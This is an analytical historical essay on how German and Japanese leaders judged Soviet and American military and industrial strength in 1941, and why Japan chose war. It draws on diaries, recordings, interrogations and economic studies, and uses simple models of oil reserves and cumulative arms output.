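The generals had some evidence for their low opinion of the Soviet army. Stalin had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of officers in the purges of the late 1930s. His army performed badly in Poland in 1939 and at first in Finland, although the Germans ignored how quickly it learned from its mistakes there. Germany had also just beaten France, which had seemed a stronger opponent, in weeks.

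Megargee does not think this evidence is enough to explain why officers who served one dictatorship expected another to collapse after its first defeat. He thinks only their racism can explain it, since they regarded the Soviet population as inferior Slavs under Jewish leadership. Racism was certainly part of it, but other observers also underrated the Soviet Union. Albert Wedemeyer, the American planner, assumed in September 1941 that Germany would have beaten it by mid-1943. But he expected this to take the Germans about two years, while they had expected it to take about three months.

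### Why the assumptions survived

On 3 July 1941, less than two weeks after the invasion began, Halder wrote that it was "probably no overstatement" to say Germany had already won the campaign. Hitler said much the same the next day and ordered planning for the postwar army. On 14 July he ordered arms production to shift from the army towards aircraft and submarines. On 23 July Halder predicted that German troops would be in Leningrad and Moscow in a month and on the Volga in early October.

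On 11 August he wrote that the Germans had "underestimated the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 divisions and had already counted 360. He thought many of these divisions were poorly armed and badly led, but whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Soviets fielded another dozen.

Halder's later editing makes the August entry less trustworthy than the July one, because the August entry shows him recognizing the problem early. He had no reason to invent the July boast, which makes him look foolish. But other documents confirm that doubts had reached the high command by August. On 6 August Walter Warlimont, a senior officer on the armed forces staff, wrote that the army would not reach its final objectives in 1941. An assessment that Hitler approved, dated 1 September, also allowed for a campaign in 1942. It falsely claimed that the high command had always taken this possibility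 into account.

Megargee argues that the generals changed their timetable but kept their belief in German superiority and Soviet weakness. Victories helped sustain that belief. The army captured more than 600,000 soldiers around Kiev in September and another 685,000 or more on the way to Moscow in October. Losses on this scale would have meant the end was close if the Soviet Union could not replace its soldiers. Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote on 5 October that "the last great collapse" was immediately ahead. Less than three weeks later, with the army stuck in the autumn mud, he wrote that the war could not end that year.

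The web page *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan* gives Kinzel's estimate of the whole Soviet army as 202 divisions, and the number of Soviet divisions destroyed by the end of 1941 as 229. The page has no named author, so the exact numbers need caution, but 202 is close to Halder's own estimate. On these figures, the German army had destroyed more divisions than its leaders had thought existed and still had not won.

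By early November, the average German infantry division was at 65 per cent of its strength and the average armoured division at 35 per cent. Halder nevertheless proposed an advance that would pass at least 250 kilometres east of Moscow. When he presented it to the army groups' chiefs of staff at Orsha on 13 November, almost everyone objected, including his own staff. He conceded that Germany could not completely destroy the enemy that year, and added that "naturally we knew that from the start". When a supply officer warned him about the shortages before Moscow, Halder replied that war also took a little luck.

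The objections at Orsha suggest that the false assumptions were strongest at the top. Supply officers and field staffs could see that their own units were running out of men and fuel. They were less able to judge what the Soviet Union had left, and in early December German intelligence told them that Soviet forces were too exhausted to attack. The Soviet army had more than four million men in the west and was about to begin a large counteroffensive.

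### What Hitler told Mannerheim

On 4 June 1942 Hitler flew to Finland for the 75th birthday of Marshal Gustaf Mannerheim, commander of the Finnish army. A Finnish radio technician, Thor Damén, had orders to record the celebrations and did not realize the two men wanted to talk privately. He put a microphone through the open window of Mannerheim's railway carriage and taped 11 minutes before German guards stopped him. The historian Bernd Wegner published a transcript in *Hitlers Besuch in Finnland* (1993), after a German police expert in voice identification found no reason to doubt the recording. It seems to be the only recording of Hitler in a political conversation that he did not know was being taped.

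Hitler admitted that Germany had not known how heavily armed the Soviet Union was. He said that if one of his generals had told him a state could field 35,000 tanks, he would have replied that the general was seeing ghosts. He also said Germany had had no idea of a factory in the Donets basin, probably at Kramatorsk, that employed more than 30,000 workers and was meant to employ over 60,000 when complete.

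Hitler's figures are less reliable than the recording. Wegner notes that the Soviet Union had about 23,200 tanks at the start of the war. By June 1942, Soviet factories had probably made another 13,000 or 14,000, if production ran evenly through 1941 and 1942. Hitler's figure of 35,000 is therefore roughly right for all the tanks the Soviet Union had used by then, but much too high for what it had when Germany attacked. He also claimed that his army had destroyed more than 34,000 tanks, while German army intelligence put the number at about 26,000.

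He had told the same story in January 1942, but said then that he would have thought anyone who credited the Soviet Union with 10,000 tanks was mad. This is more useful evidence of what he believed before the invasion, because it suggests he expected fewer than 10,000. If so, he had rejected the figure Guderian had published four years earlier.

Hitler also told Mannerheim that he would have been even more determined to attack if he had known the truth. In his 1951 memoirs, however, Guderian recalled Hitler saying on 4 August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed the book's figures. The recording is the better source for Hitler's words, but he was speaking to an ally he wanted to keep in the war. Wegner points out that Mannerheim knew the Soviet army too well to accept excuses, so admitting the mistake made Hitler more credible. It also let him stress the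 danger from the Soviet Union and present his invasion as self-defence. He claimed to have decided on war after talks with the Soviet foreign minister in November 1940, but he had already decided in July.

### When American power would matter

Hitler recognized American economic strength long before the war. In *Mein Kampf* he contrasted the "immense inner strength" of the United States, whose economic base lay on its own continent, with the weakness of Europe's colonial powers. The military historian Klaus Schmider (2021), in *Hitler's Pre-War Assessment of the United States and Japan*, finds a similar view in Hitler's early speeches, private conversations and manuscripts. Hitler saw the Americans as a future rival and admired their technology, their economy and their racist laws. Schmider thinks historians have relied too much on Hitler's public wartime speeches, which emphasize the supposed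 racial inferiority of Americans and Jewish influence in Washington.

From the summer of 1940, Hitler's planning took direct account of the United States. In *Roosevelt and Hitler*, an essay first published in 1989, Junker (2023) quotes Hitler's remark on 31 July 1940 that Britain's hope was "Russia and America". Hitler reasoned that defeating the Soviet Union would free Japan to expand in East Asia, which would keep the United States occupied there. He expected that Britain would then have no one left to rely on and would make peace.

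In December 1940 Hitler told General Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, that Germany had to solve its problems on the continent in 1941 because the United States could intervene from 1942. This deadline gave him a reason to move quickly against the Soviet Union. On 14 July 1941 he said that destroying the Soviet Union was the only way to keep the United States out of the war, and that even this would require Germany and Japan to stand firmly together.

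Until December 1941 Hitler tried hard to avoid a war with the Americans. He kept German submarines under tight control and barred propagandists from using the phrase "unrestricted submarine warfare". He kept to this policy even after a submarine and the American destroyer *Greer* fought on 4 September 1941, against the advice of Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy. The Tripartite Pact of September 1940, in which Germany, Italy and Japan promised to help each other if the United States attacked one of them, was also meant to deter Roosevelt. It had the opposite effect, and American aid to Britain grew.

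The German military attaché in Washington, General Friedrich von Boetticher, probably strengthened Hitler's belief that he had time. Boetticher recognized America's industrial potential but stressed how long the Americans would need to turn it into forces. He also expected isolationists and cautious American officers to restrain Roosevelt. Much of this was reasonable, since in 1940 the US Army had hardly any tanks ready for combat. His political judgement was worse, because he attributed much of the pressure for war to Jewish influence.

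Schmider, in *Hitler's Fatal Miscalculation*, describes Hitler's meeting on 29 November 1941 with Fritz Todt, the armaments minister, and Walter Rohland, an industrialist who had just seen Soviet tanks at the front. Todt said that Germany's enemies, with American deliveries, could already make so many armoured vehicles that Germany had to negotiate peace. Hitler replied that there was almost no chance of doing so. The best-known account of this conversation is Rohland's memoir, published decades later. But General Friedrich Fromm, responsible for the army's equipment, had reached almost the same conclusion a month before the meeting.

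Hitler thought German industry could produce much more. *The Crisis of the German War Economy, 1940–1941* (Schmider 2021) finds that he expected to raise output through simpler designs and better use of labour and raw materials. He had a precedent in early 1940, when a late burst of production supplied much of the ammunition and many of the tanks for the attack on France. He was right about German industry, since munitions output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1944, but American output rose more than ninefold in the same period. Hitler also expected the fighting in the east to ease once the Soviet Union lost the Donets industrial region, but the fighting did not ease.

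### Göring's remark and his interrogation

Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, supposedly said that all the Americans could make was razor blades. The amateur history page *World War II: German Assessments of America* repeats the remark without a date or source. The best-known version comes from the papers of Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, published in 1953. Rommel recalled that in the autumn of 1942 he told Göring that American shells had penetrated his tanks, and that Göring refused to believe him. Even if the quotation is exact, Göring said it about nine months after Germany declared war on the United States, in an argument over a defeat in Africa, so it is weak evidence of what German leaders believed in 1941.

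Göring gave almost the opposite account when Major Kenneth Hechler of the US Army questioned him on 25 July 1945. He said he had considered it his duty to keep the United States out of the war and had warned Hitler about its economic and technical potential, especially in the air. He also said he had told Hitler that American industry, especially carmakers, could convert to war production comparatively easily.

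Documents from 1940 and 1941 support parts of this. Göring said that German policy in 1941 was to put up with incidents at sea and stay out of war with the United States, and Hitler's orders to the navy confirm it. In the summer of 1941, Göring's air force adopted a plan to quadruple its strength. The plan is more consistent with serious concern about British and American aircraft production than with the razor-blade remark, though it does not show what Göring told Hitler about Detroit.

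Other parts of his testimony are doubtful. Göring claimed that Hitler expected the Americans to stay out because they had gained so little from the First World War. That may describe Hitler's view in 1938 or 1939, but from July 1940 Hitler repeatedly planned for American intervention. Göring's supposed forecast about the car industry is also suspiciously accurate. By July 1945 what American carmakers had done was well known, and he offered no wartime document as evidence of the forecast.

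His admission that American shipbuilding had surprised him is more believable, because it did him no credit. He said the Germans had dismissed claims that a ship could be launched in eight to ten days, even after they learned that yards were assembling prefabricated parts. German builders needed nine months for a Danube vessel. Yet he told Hechler that German engineers could estimate American production "quite accurately". That may have been true of steel or aircraft, where they could work from known plant and materials, but they did not foresee the new method in shipbuilding.

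### The leak and the declaration of war

On 4 December 1941 the *Chicago Tribune*, which opposed American entry into the war, published the main contents of the Victory Program, the Army's secret estimate of what it would need to defeat Germany. An Army officer had given the document to Senator Burton Wheeler, an isolationist, who let the reporter Chesly Manly see it. The article described armed forces of more than ten million people, including five million to fight in Europe, that could be ready for a full offensive by July 1943.

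The German embassy's chargé d'affaires, Hans Thomsen, reported the article to Berlin at once. German leaders now had the Americans' own estimate of how long mobilization would take, which was a year longer than Hitler had assumed. The plan also confirmed that the United States intended to defeat Germany before Japan.

Hitler cited the plan on 11 December as proof that Roosevelt had meant to attack Germany by 1943, but it probably did not cause his decision. Junker finds that by 4 December at the latest, before Berlin could have considered the article, Hitler had agreed to join Japan in a war against the United States. In April he had promised Yosuke Matsuoka, the Japanese foreign minister, German support even if Japan attacked first, although the Tripartite Pact required it only if the United States attacked.

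Hitler did not know that Japan planned to strike Pearl Harbor. Four days after the attack, Germany, Italy and Japan signed a new treaty in Berlin, promising to fight until victory and not to make a separate peace. Germany then declared war on the United States.

The high command was not very alarmed. Halder's diary did not mention America's entry into the war. On 14 December the armed forces staff argued in a paper that Japan had upset the Allies' plans and that they could not begin a major operation before the autumn of 1942. If the Allies then attacked in the European theatre, the staff expected them to land in North Africa or Norway. They did land in North Africa that November. Hitler broadly agreed with the paper, but on 3 January 1942 he told the Japanese ambassador that he did not yet know how to defeat the United States.

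### Did Hitler dismiss American strength or fear it?

Hitler's declaration of war on the United States has puzzled historians because Germany was already struggling in the Soviet Union. In 1965 Andreas Hillgruber argued that Hitler knew he had lost the initiative and made the declaration as a gesture to hide this. Schmider objects that this attributes Hitler's outlook in 1945 to him in 1941, when Germany held most of the continent and its troops were close to Moscow.

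Gerhard Weinberg argued in 1980 that Hitler and his advisers consistently underestimated American military potential and so saw little reason to avoid war once Japan was willing to fight. Their racial ideology helped them dismiss a mixed population that they thought Jews controlled. Weinberg also saw practical motives. Submarines could attack shipping off the American coast, and Germany would gain the help of the Japanese navy, then the third largest in the world, without waiting years to build its own battleships. German submarines sank a great many ships off that coast in the first half of 1942.

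The historians Adam Tooze, Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman think Hitler took American power very seriously. Tooze sees the size of the American economy as a main reason for Hitler's hurry to conquer resources in the east. In *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), Simms and Laderman argue that he thought war with the United States was coming anyway, and that Lend-Lease was already keeping his enemies in the fight. He therefore gambled on going to war while Japan could divide American forces and before American industry was fully mobilized.

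Eberhard Jäckel had made a similar argument in 1981. He thought Hitler expected the Americans to enter the war soon and wanted them to have to fight on two oceans. Ian Kershaw added in 2007 that the growing conflict between American warships and German submarines made war look close, and that Germany did not want to leave Japan to face the United States alone.

Schmider also looks for a rational calculation, but he finds these explanations incomplete. Japan had not made its attack depend on a German declaration of war. After the attack, Germany could have offered vague support and let the Americans turn to the Pacific. Hitler had never been especially loyal to his other allies. His diplomats did not even ask Japan to blockade Vladivostok, a Soviet port on the Pacific, and they curtly rejected the idea when the German ambassador in Tokyo suggested it.

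Part of the answer may be what Germany obtained in return, Japan's promise not to make a separate peace. Talks between Japan and the United States in the spring of 1941 had worried Hitler, because a settlement would have let the Americans concentrate on Europe. The treaty of 11 December gave him some protection against that, though the guarantee was weak because Japan could have broken it.

The evidence suggests that Hitler feared American power more than he scorned it. He held back his submarines for two years and told his staff that he had to finish the war on the continent before 1942, which he would not have done if he had thought the United States was weak. Ideology still mattered. Simms argues in his biography that hostility to the United States was part of Hitler's thinking from the beginning, which would have made war seem more natural to him, but that hostility does not show that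 he thought the country was weak. Megargee reports that Hitler and most of his generals expected American entry to make no great difference, but only if Germany won in the east first.

Hitler's gamble therefore depended on defeating the Soviet Union, which he and his generals continued to underestimate. The staff paper of 14 December assumed that Germany could do this in 1942 and then use the resources of European Russia to hold off Britain and the United States indefinitely. In 1942 Soviet factories made nearly four times as many tanks as they had the year before.

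## Why did Japan attack a country it knew to be far stronger?

Japan's leaders attacked the United States in December 1941 because they would not give up their conquests in China and expected their chances in a war to get worse every month. They knew the American economy was much larger than Japan's. In October 1940 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet and would later plan the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that fighting the United States would be "like fighting the whole world". A year later he predicted that the war would last several years and exhaust Japan's materials.

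Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of Malaya, Singapore and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded with a trade embargo that cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China.

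Record puts the American industrial advantage at ten to one. The gap in total output was smaller, just under five to one on the 1938 GDP figures. Either ratio meant that Japan would probably lose a long war. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, finds that the officers in charge of army and navy operations predicted a long war before the fighting began.

### The army's economists

In 1939 Soviet forces defeated the Japanese army at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. Colonel Hideo Iwakuro of the Army Ministry then wanted research on economic warfare for a possible war against Britain and the United States. According to the historian Kuniaki Makino in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, he gave the job to Jiro Akimaru, a lieutenant colonel in the army's accounting branch. Akimaru recruited economists from very different schools of thought. The most important was Hiromi Arisawa, an expert on war economies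 who was on leave from Tokyo Imperial University after his arrest in 1938.

The unit's interim paper of December 1940, which Arisawa probably wrote, came close to distinguishing latent from fielded power. It argued that a country's strength in war included "potential war power" as well as existing armaments. Makino (2016), in *『経済戦の本質』（陸軍秋丸機関中間報告案）*, reprints the interim paper's three rules for measuring the economic part of that strength.

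1. A country's economic strength depends on its weakest point.
2. It is greater the more the country can use at the outbreak of war, and the less time it needs to mobilize the rest.
3. It also depends on how the country's economic power rises or falls as the war goes on.

Under the second rule, a country's strength depends partly on its conversion lag, so the United States was weaker in 1941 than its steel output suggested. The economists added that economic power could decide a war only if the armed forces could hold off the enemy in the meantime.

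In July 1941 the unit finished a two-volume study of Britain and the United States as a combined economy. The top-secret second volume, which ran to 322 pages, separated existing power, meaning military equipment and stocks, from latent power, and covered only latent power. The unit examined resources, transport, industry and how much hardship civilians could bear, looking for weaknesses to attack.

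The army's economists found few weak points in the combined British and American economies. Britain lacked oil, but the American surplus more than covered the shortage. They judged British shipping to be the best target. *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査（其二）』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）* (Makino, 2015) sets out their reasoning. Britain depended on American supplies, including $5.75 billion worth of finished munitions that had to cross the ocean. American ships had no spare capacity, so British ships had to carry these supplies, and Britain needed at least 11 million tons of shipping to keep going. The economists thought British and American yards together could build at most 2.5 million tons in 1941 and 4 million in 1942. If Germany and Italy sank more than that, British resistance would decline rapidly.

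The argument was sound within its limits, but it relied on a low estimate of American shipbuilding. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked American yards alone for 8 million tons that year. The estimate and Roosevelt's request may be in different measures of tonnage, which would narrow the gap.

The economists recommended attacking British shipping and production, and widening the war to Britain's colonies to cut off its supplies. In their companion study of Germany, they urged Japan to advance south. Their recommendations gave the army a way to fight, even though their figures showed how strong the enemy was.

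### Did the army suppress the findings?

Arisawa said after the war that the army had disliked the report and burned every copy. He and Akimaru recalled telling the army that British and American economic strength was 20 times Japan's. For decades historians had little evidence to check these accounts against. The report's first volume turned up among Arisawa's books after his death, and in 2014 Makino found the second for sale on a second-hand book website. Both are now in the University of Tokyo's economics collection, and Makino has since reassessed them in *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）*.

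The surviving documents contradict the story that the study was burned. Two of the unit's publications from 1942 refer to the study as already distributed. Neither volume of the study contains the 20-to-one ratio or any account of Japan's economy. Akimaru may have given the figure aloud, but it would have exaggerated the gap in total output. In 1938 the British and American economies together were a little over six times the size of Japan's.

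Akimaru's memory of who heard the results is more reliable. He described a briefing in July 1941 for the heads of the Army Ministry and the General Staff, and the date on the study is consistent with this. The audience's conclusions are harder to establish. The economist Kaname Akamatsu, who had worked for the General Staff, said in 1971 that he had heard the unit judged a war with America to be safe. Arisawa and his colleague Ichiro Nakayama firmly denied it.

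Makino thinks Akamatsu's version shows how the army interpreted the report. Takekatsu Endo, an officer who had worked with Akimaru, recalled that others had already decided on war and treated the research as advice on how to fight it. He thought the economists had catered to this mood. The report's recommendations closely resemble the government's plan of November 1941 for ending the war, though this does not prove that the planners copied them. In March 1942 Colonel Kikusaburo Okada, who handled war supplies at the Army Ministry, argued in a newspaper discussion that Japan could make Britain and America yield by taking colonies and sinking ships.

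Makino also says that anyone who read the study carefully and knew the state of Japan's economy would have seen how reckless the war was. His evidence seems decisive against the claim that the study was suppressed. The army had the unwelcome information and used the parts that suited it.

### The Total War Research Institute's exercise

The government founded the Total War Research Institute in the autumn of 1940 to train able officials and officers. In the summer of 1941 its first students acted as the cabinet of "Blue Country", which stood for Japan. Umpires gave them a series of imaginary events set between August 1941 and October 1942, and the students decided how to respond. Their summaries, mostly dated 23 August 1941, survive in translation as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*.

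In the exercise, imports from the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies stopped in October. The cabinet decided to take the Indies by force, and the invasion began on 15 November. In early December the Americans declared a neutral zone off the Philippines and sank Japanese transports. The war minister wanted to attack the United States at once, but the cabinet sided with the premier, who urged caution. At a joint conference the high command demanded war and got it.

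The economy was already under strain. The players cut the rice ration by about a tenth between August and December. Coal ran short on two of Japan's main islands. The services had requisitioned so many ships that coastal transport suffered. In 1942, growing numbers of seamen left their jobs. An air raid on Tokyo in January burned an estimated 32,000 houses.

By the summer of 1942 in the game, Japan had won a great naval battle, but American air and submarine attacks kept growing, apparently with help from Soviet bases. The war minister wanted to fight the Soviet Union too. Players representing the Planning Board, the cabinet agency that allocated scarce materials, doubted that the economy could support a war with the Soviets. Another joint conference chose that war anyway.

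The summaries by the players' cabinet, War Ministry and Planning Board end in October 1942 with Japan badly overstretched and still fighting. A popular account goes further, holding that the institute concluded in late August 1941 that Japan would lose any war with the United States. *Momentum to War* (2026), a post on the blog Friar Musings, repeats this account and adds that War Ministry and General Staff intelligence had reached similar estimates. Participants may well have predicted defeat in the discussion the institute had scheduled for after the exercise.

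The exercise was also not a forecast in every detail, because the umpires invented the American moves and presumably the naval victory. The players' own choices are better evidence. They were young officials who could study the economic problem, and their imaginary government repeatedly started the next war even though they kept noticing that Japan lacked the means to fight it.

The institute's influence is also uncertain. Kazuo Horiba, a former staff member, told the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946) that its members never took part in real policy and that neither the cabinet nor the General Staff used its work. He had a reason to play down its influence, since prosecutors were presenting the exercise as preparation for aggressive war. But *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political* also describes a research body that did not advise the government. There is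 therefore little evidence that the exercise played a role in the actual decision, even though it closely anticipated events.

### The closing window

In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress authorized a vast expansion of the American fleet. Large warships take years to build, so the new ships would change the balance mainly in 1943 and 1944. Japan's yards could not keep up, and the Japanese navy expected its strength relative to the American fleet to fall steeply by then.

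Shipbuilding made this danger unusually easy to predict. Congress had announced the naval programme publicly, and the time needed to build a battleship was fairly well known, whereas a foreign planner had to guess how fast Detroit would learn to make tanks. Goldsmith's figures show the American lead over Japan growing in munitions as a whole. However, Pearl Harbor caused some of the later increase, so the figures overstate the lead Japan would have faced if it had stayed at peace.

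The United States also moved its fleet from California to Pearl Harbor and sent B-17 heavy bombers to the Philippines. Record describes both moves as attempts at deterrence, but they gave Japanese planners who already expected war more reason not to wait.

Oil set a shorter deadline. If the embargo removed 80 per cent of normal supply, the time a reserve would last was

T = S / (c − 0.2)

where T is in years, S is the reserve measured in years of normal use, and c is current use as a fraction of normal. To take a simple case, a reserve equal to one year's normal use would last 15 months. Rationing that cut use by a quarter would stretch it to about 22 months. Fighting that raised use by a fifth would shorten it to 12, unless Japan captured new supplies. Rationing could postpone the day when the fleet ran out of fuel, but by then the American fleet would be larger.

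Japan's choices in the autumn of 1941 looked like this.

| Choice | Oil | Naval balance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | Reserve, then the Dutch East Indies if Japan could capture and ship the oil | The best Japan could expect | War with a much stronger country |
| Wait | Reserve falls each month | Worsens, especially from 1943 | Loss of the means to fight later |
| Accept American terms | Trade resumes | Worsens, but matters less in peace | Withdrawal from China and Indochina, and continued dependence on American trade |

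If war was certain, Japan was better off fighting at once than waiting. Record finds that by the middle of 1941 Japanese leaders believed it was certain. But the advantage of fighting early was not a reason to reject a settlement, which would have ended the oil shortage and made the naval ratio much less urgent. The case for war therefore depended on how bad Japan's leaders thought accepting American terms would be.

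Japan could also have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies and left the Americans to decide whether to intervene. The institute's players tried something like this, and the umpires brought the United States in within weeks. Nobody knows what Roosevelt would have done. Japan's commanders were unwilling to leave American forces in the Philippines beside the sea route for shipping captured oil home, and they attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering with the advance south.

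### How the war was supposed to end

Emperor Hirohito told Hideki Tojo, who had become prime minister in October, to explain how Japan could end the war. Colonel Akiho Ishii drafted the answer, and a conference of government and military leaders approved it on 15 November 1941. Hata summarizes the plan in *Comparative Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43*. Japan would seize the resources of Southeast Asia, use them to hold out for years, and work with Germany to defeat Britain. If Germany also beat the Soviet Union, the United States would lose the will to continue fighting. The planners hoped for something like a draw, since they had no means of conquering the United States.

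Their first assumption, that Germany would win, was already in doubt, because General Halder had postponed that victory at Orsha two days before the conference approved the Japanese plan. Hitler declared war on the United States partly in the hope that Japan would divide American forces, so each ally was relying on the other to solve its main problem.

To hold the conquered territory, the planners hoped to force the Americans into a bloody advance from island to island until they gave up. This plan required a limited perimeter with enough ships and aircraft to defend it. Hata gives the original limits as Burma, Timor and Rabaul, a port in New Britain. After easy victories in early 1942, planners extended their ambitions to India, Australia and Hawaii. The navy's defeat at Midway that June ended the plans for Hawaii. In March 1942 Japanese leaders expected no full American counterattack before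 the middle of 1943. Hata suggests they may have taken this date from the leaked Victory Program.

Japanese industry could not use the captured oil until ships brought it home. The same merchant fleet had to carry troops, food, coal and iron ore, so each ship the services took for an invasion left one fewer for the economy. Japanese planners assumed that shipyards could replace enough of the lost ships to keep this traffic moving. Losses in 1942 roughly matched the navy's forecast. From 1943, as more American submarines reached the Pacific, losses rose far above both the forecasts and the output of Japan's yards.

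*Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (2024) describes how Japan responded by building merchant ships faster and replacing some imports with domestic materials. These measures delayed the effects of the blockade, but the prewar forecast had underestimated how much the attacking force would grow. The Akimaru economists had seen that sinking merchant ships could bring down an island economy, and they had applied the idea to Britain.

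The last assumption was that the Americans would negotiate. Matsumoto, in *「決戦」と「講和」*, finds that Japanese leaders imagined a peace like the one that ended the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan had won large battles in that war without threatening Russia's survival, and Russia had settled. Many leaders also thought Americans were soft, divided and unwilling to suffer for distant islands. Yamamoto disagreed, warning two months before Pearl Harbor that as long as Japan was winning, "the United States will never stop fighting".

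Technocrats around the Planning Board and the Commerce Ministry explained away the material gap by arguing that national power also included organization, technical skill and the spirit of the people. Mimura (2011), in *Japan's New Order and Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere*, quotes the engineer Shigeyoshi Matsumae, who compared a fully mobilized state to a spinning top that grows steadier as it turns faster. Organization does matter, as the Soviet Union showed in 1942. But Soviet factories had years of experience in mass production, and Matsumae's comparison gave no reason to think that Japan could make up a similar deficit in steel or oil.

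### A reasoned gamble or a failure to retreat?

By the autumn of 1941, Japan's leaders saw a choice between economic strangulation, the surrender of their empire and a war they might lose. Record thinks pride and fear of economic destruction led them to choose war, and that no Japanese government could have accepted the American terms without humiliation. He rejects the view that the leaders were simply irrational.

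A simple calculation shows what this argument requires. Give a negotiated draw the value W, total defeat the value D and acceptance of the American terms the value C. War is the better choice if the chance of a draw is greater than

(C − D) / (W − D)

If victory (W) is worth 100 and defeat (D) is worth 0, a leader who values concession at 10 should fight when the chance of winning is above 10 percent, while one who values it at 50 should fight only when the chance is above 50 percent. Japanese leaders saw concession as close to defeat, so even a small chance of winning was enough for them to fight. According to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk, people often gamble more readily when every safe option looks like a loss.

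The weak point is the value they gave to concession. Withdrawing from China would have forfeited four years of the army's sacrifice and much of its standing, but left Japan's cities, people and government intact. Yamamoto had predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. A leader who took him seriously should have seen a very large difference between C and D.

The other interpretation is that Japan's institutions could not weigh that difference because nobody with enough authority was willing to propose retreat. On 12 October 1941 Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe met the foreign, war and navy ministers and the head of the Planning Board at a house in Ogikubo, in Tokyo. Records at the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records show that Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda still saw room for agreement, including on the stationing of troops. Tojo, then war minister, would not give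 way on the troops in China. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, could have said plainly that the navy did not expect to win, but he left the decision to Konoe, who resigned within days.

The plan for ending the war received little scrutiny either. Hata finds very few traces of discussion before its approval, although the country's survival depended on its assumptions. He also reports that Koichi Kido, the emperor's close adviser, said late in life that he had chosen a hopeless war so that Japan could start again. Kido seems to have found this purpose after the disaster, so his remark is poor evidence of what he thought in 1941.

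The two interpretations explain different decisions. Once Japan's leaders had refused to withdraw from China, the naval and oil figures support their choice to attack early rather than late. The second interpretation better explains the refusal to withdraw. The army would not admit that its war in China had failed, the navy would not admit that it could not win the next war, and no civilian could overrule them. Record blames Japanese policy in the 1930s for leaving the country with such bad choices, so his defence of the leaders' rationality is a narrow one.

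## Could a rival have forecast when the forces would arrive?

An informed observer in 1941 could have predicted to within about a year when American forces would reach Europe in strength. US Army planners expected to be ready for large operations in July 1943. Hitler thought the Americans could intervene from 1942, and Japanese leaders expected no full counterattack before the middle of 1943. The Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942 and in northern France in June 1944, so all these dates were reasonable. Axis leaders were much worse at predicting how their enemies would behave under attack, which nobody could have inferred from industrial capacity.

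### Annual output and accumulated weapons

A country's annual arms output is a flow that adds to its stock of arms. In Goldsmith's figures, which Harrison reprints, American output passed Germany's in 1942, at $20 billion against $8.5 billion. But Germany had been arming heavily since the mid-1930s. The next table shows each country's cumulative output from the beginning of 1935, in billions of dollars, before losses.

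| End of year | United States | Germany | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.5 | 12 | 8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1940 | 3 | 18 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 1941 | 7.5 | 24 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 1942 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 33 | 21.5 | 8 |
| 1943 | 65.5 | 46 | 47 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 1944 | 107.5 | 63 | 63 | 43.5 | 18.5 |

The United States was still $5 billion behind Germany in cumulative production at the end of 1942. It gained $24.5 billion on Germany in 1943, so if both countries produced evenly through the year, it caught up around the middle of March. Britain produced slightly more than Germany in 1941 and 1942 but never caught up in cumulative production, because it had started so far behind.

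Losses change the date. Let S be a country's stock at the end of a year, P its output that year, and d the share of last year's stock that it loses or scraps. Then

S (this year) = (1 − d) × S (last year) + P

Suppose both countries lose the same share of their weapons each year, d, and each began 1940 with every weapon it had made since 1935. If d is about 14 per cent, the United States is ahead by the end of 1942, because Germany had more old weapons to lose. German losses in 1942 were probably much heavier than American ones, which would put the United States ahead sooner.

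When d is close to 1, the stock is little more than the latest year's output. The Soviet Union came close to this in 1941, when it lost most of its prewar tanks and aircraft. Its annual output is therefore a better guide to its strength in 1942 than its total output since 1935.

Subtracting gifts to allies makes the date later. If a fifth of American output went to Lend-Lease from 1941 onward, the Americans passed Germany around the beginning of August 1943 instead of in March. If they also used a third of the remainder against Japan from 1942, they did not pass Germany before the end of 1944. The one-third share is invented, but it shows how much a second theatre can matter. Germany's weapons were also spread over several fronts, and American tanks in British hands still fought Germans.

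Adding up whole coalitions causes a different problem. From 1935 to the end of 1940, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada together made $22 billion worth of arms, compared with $21 billion for Germany and Japan. But they were not yet fighting together, and Germany could attack them one at a time.

Forces arrive later than weapons because a campaign also needs trained units, ships to carry them, and agreement among the allies. If these preparations run side by side, the forces arrive when the last one is complete. In 1941 American planners could estimate when the weapons, units and ships would be ready, which pointed to roughly the middle of 1943. The Allies did not settle on a campaign until late 1943, and they landed in northern France 11 months after the planners' date.

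### Signs visible in 1940 and 1941

Several American decisions gave advance notice of what was coming.

| Sign | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| More money for defence, from May 1940 | Rapid growth in output from January 1942, and a peak in November 1943 | 20 months to the rapid growth, 42 to the peak |
| Naval expansion law, July 1940 | New warships, mainly in 1943 and 1944 | 2½ to 4½ years |
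| Conscription, September 1940 | Trained divisions | About a year for each new division, then a wait for ships |
| Construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal, from September 1940 | Full operation in early 1942 | About 17 months |
| Machine-tool orders, 1940–41 | Tools in the factories | 6 to 12 months |

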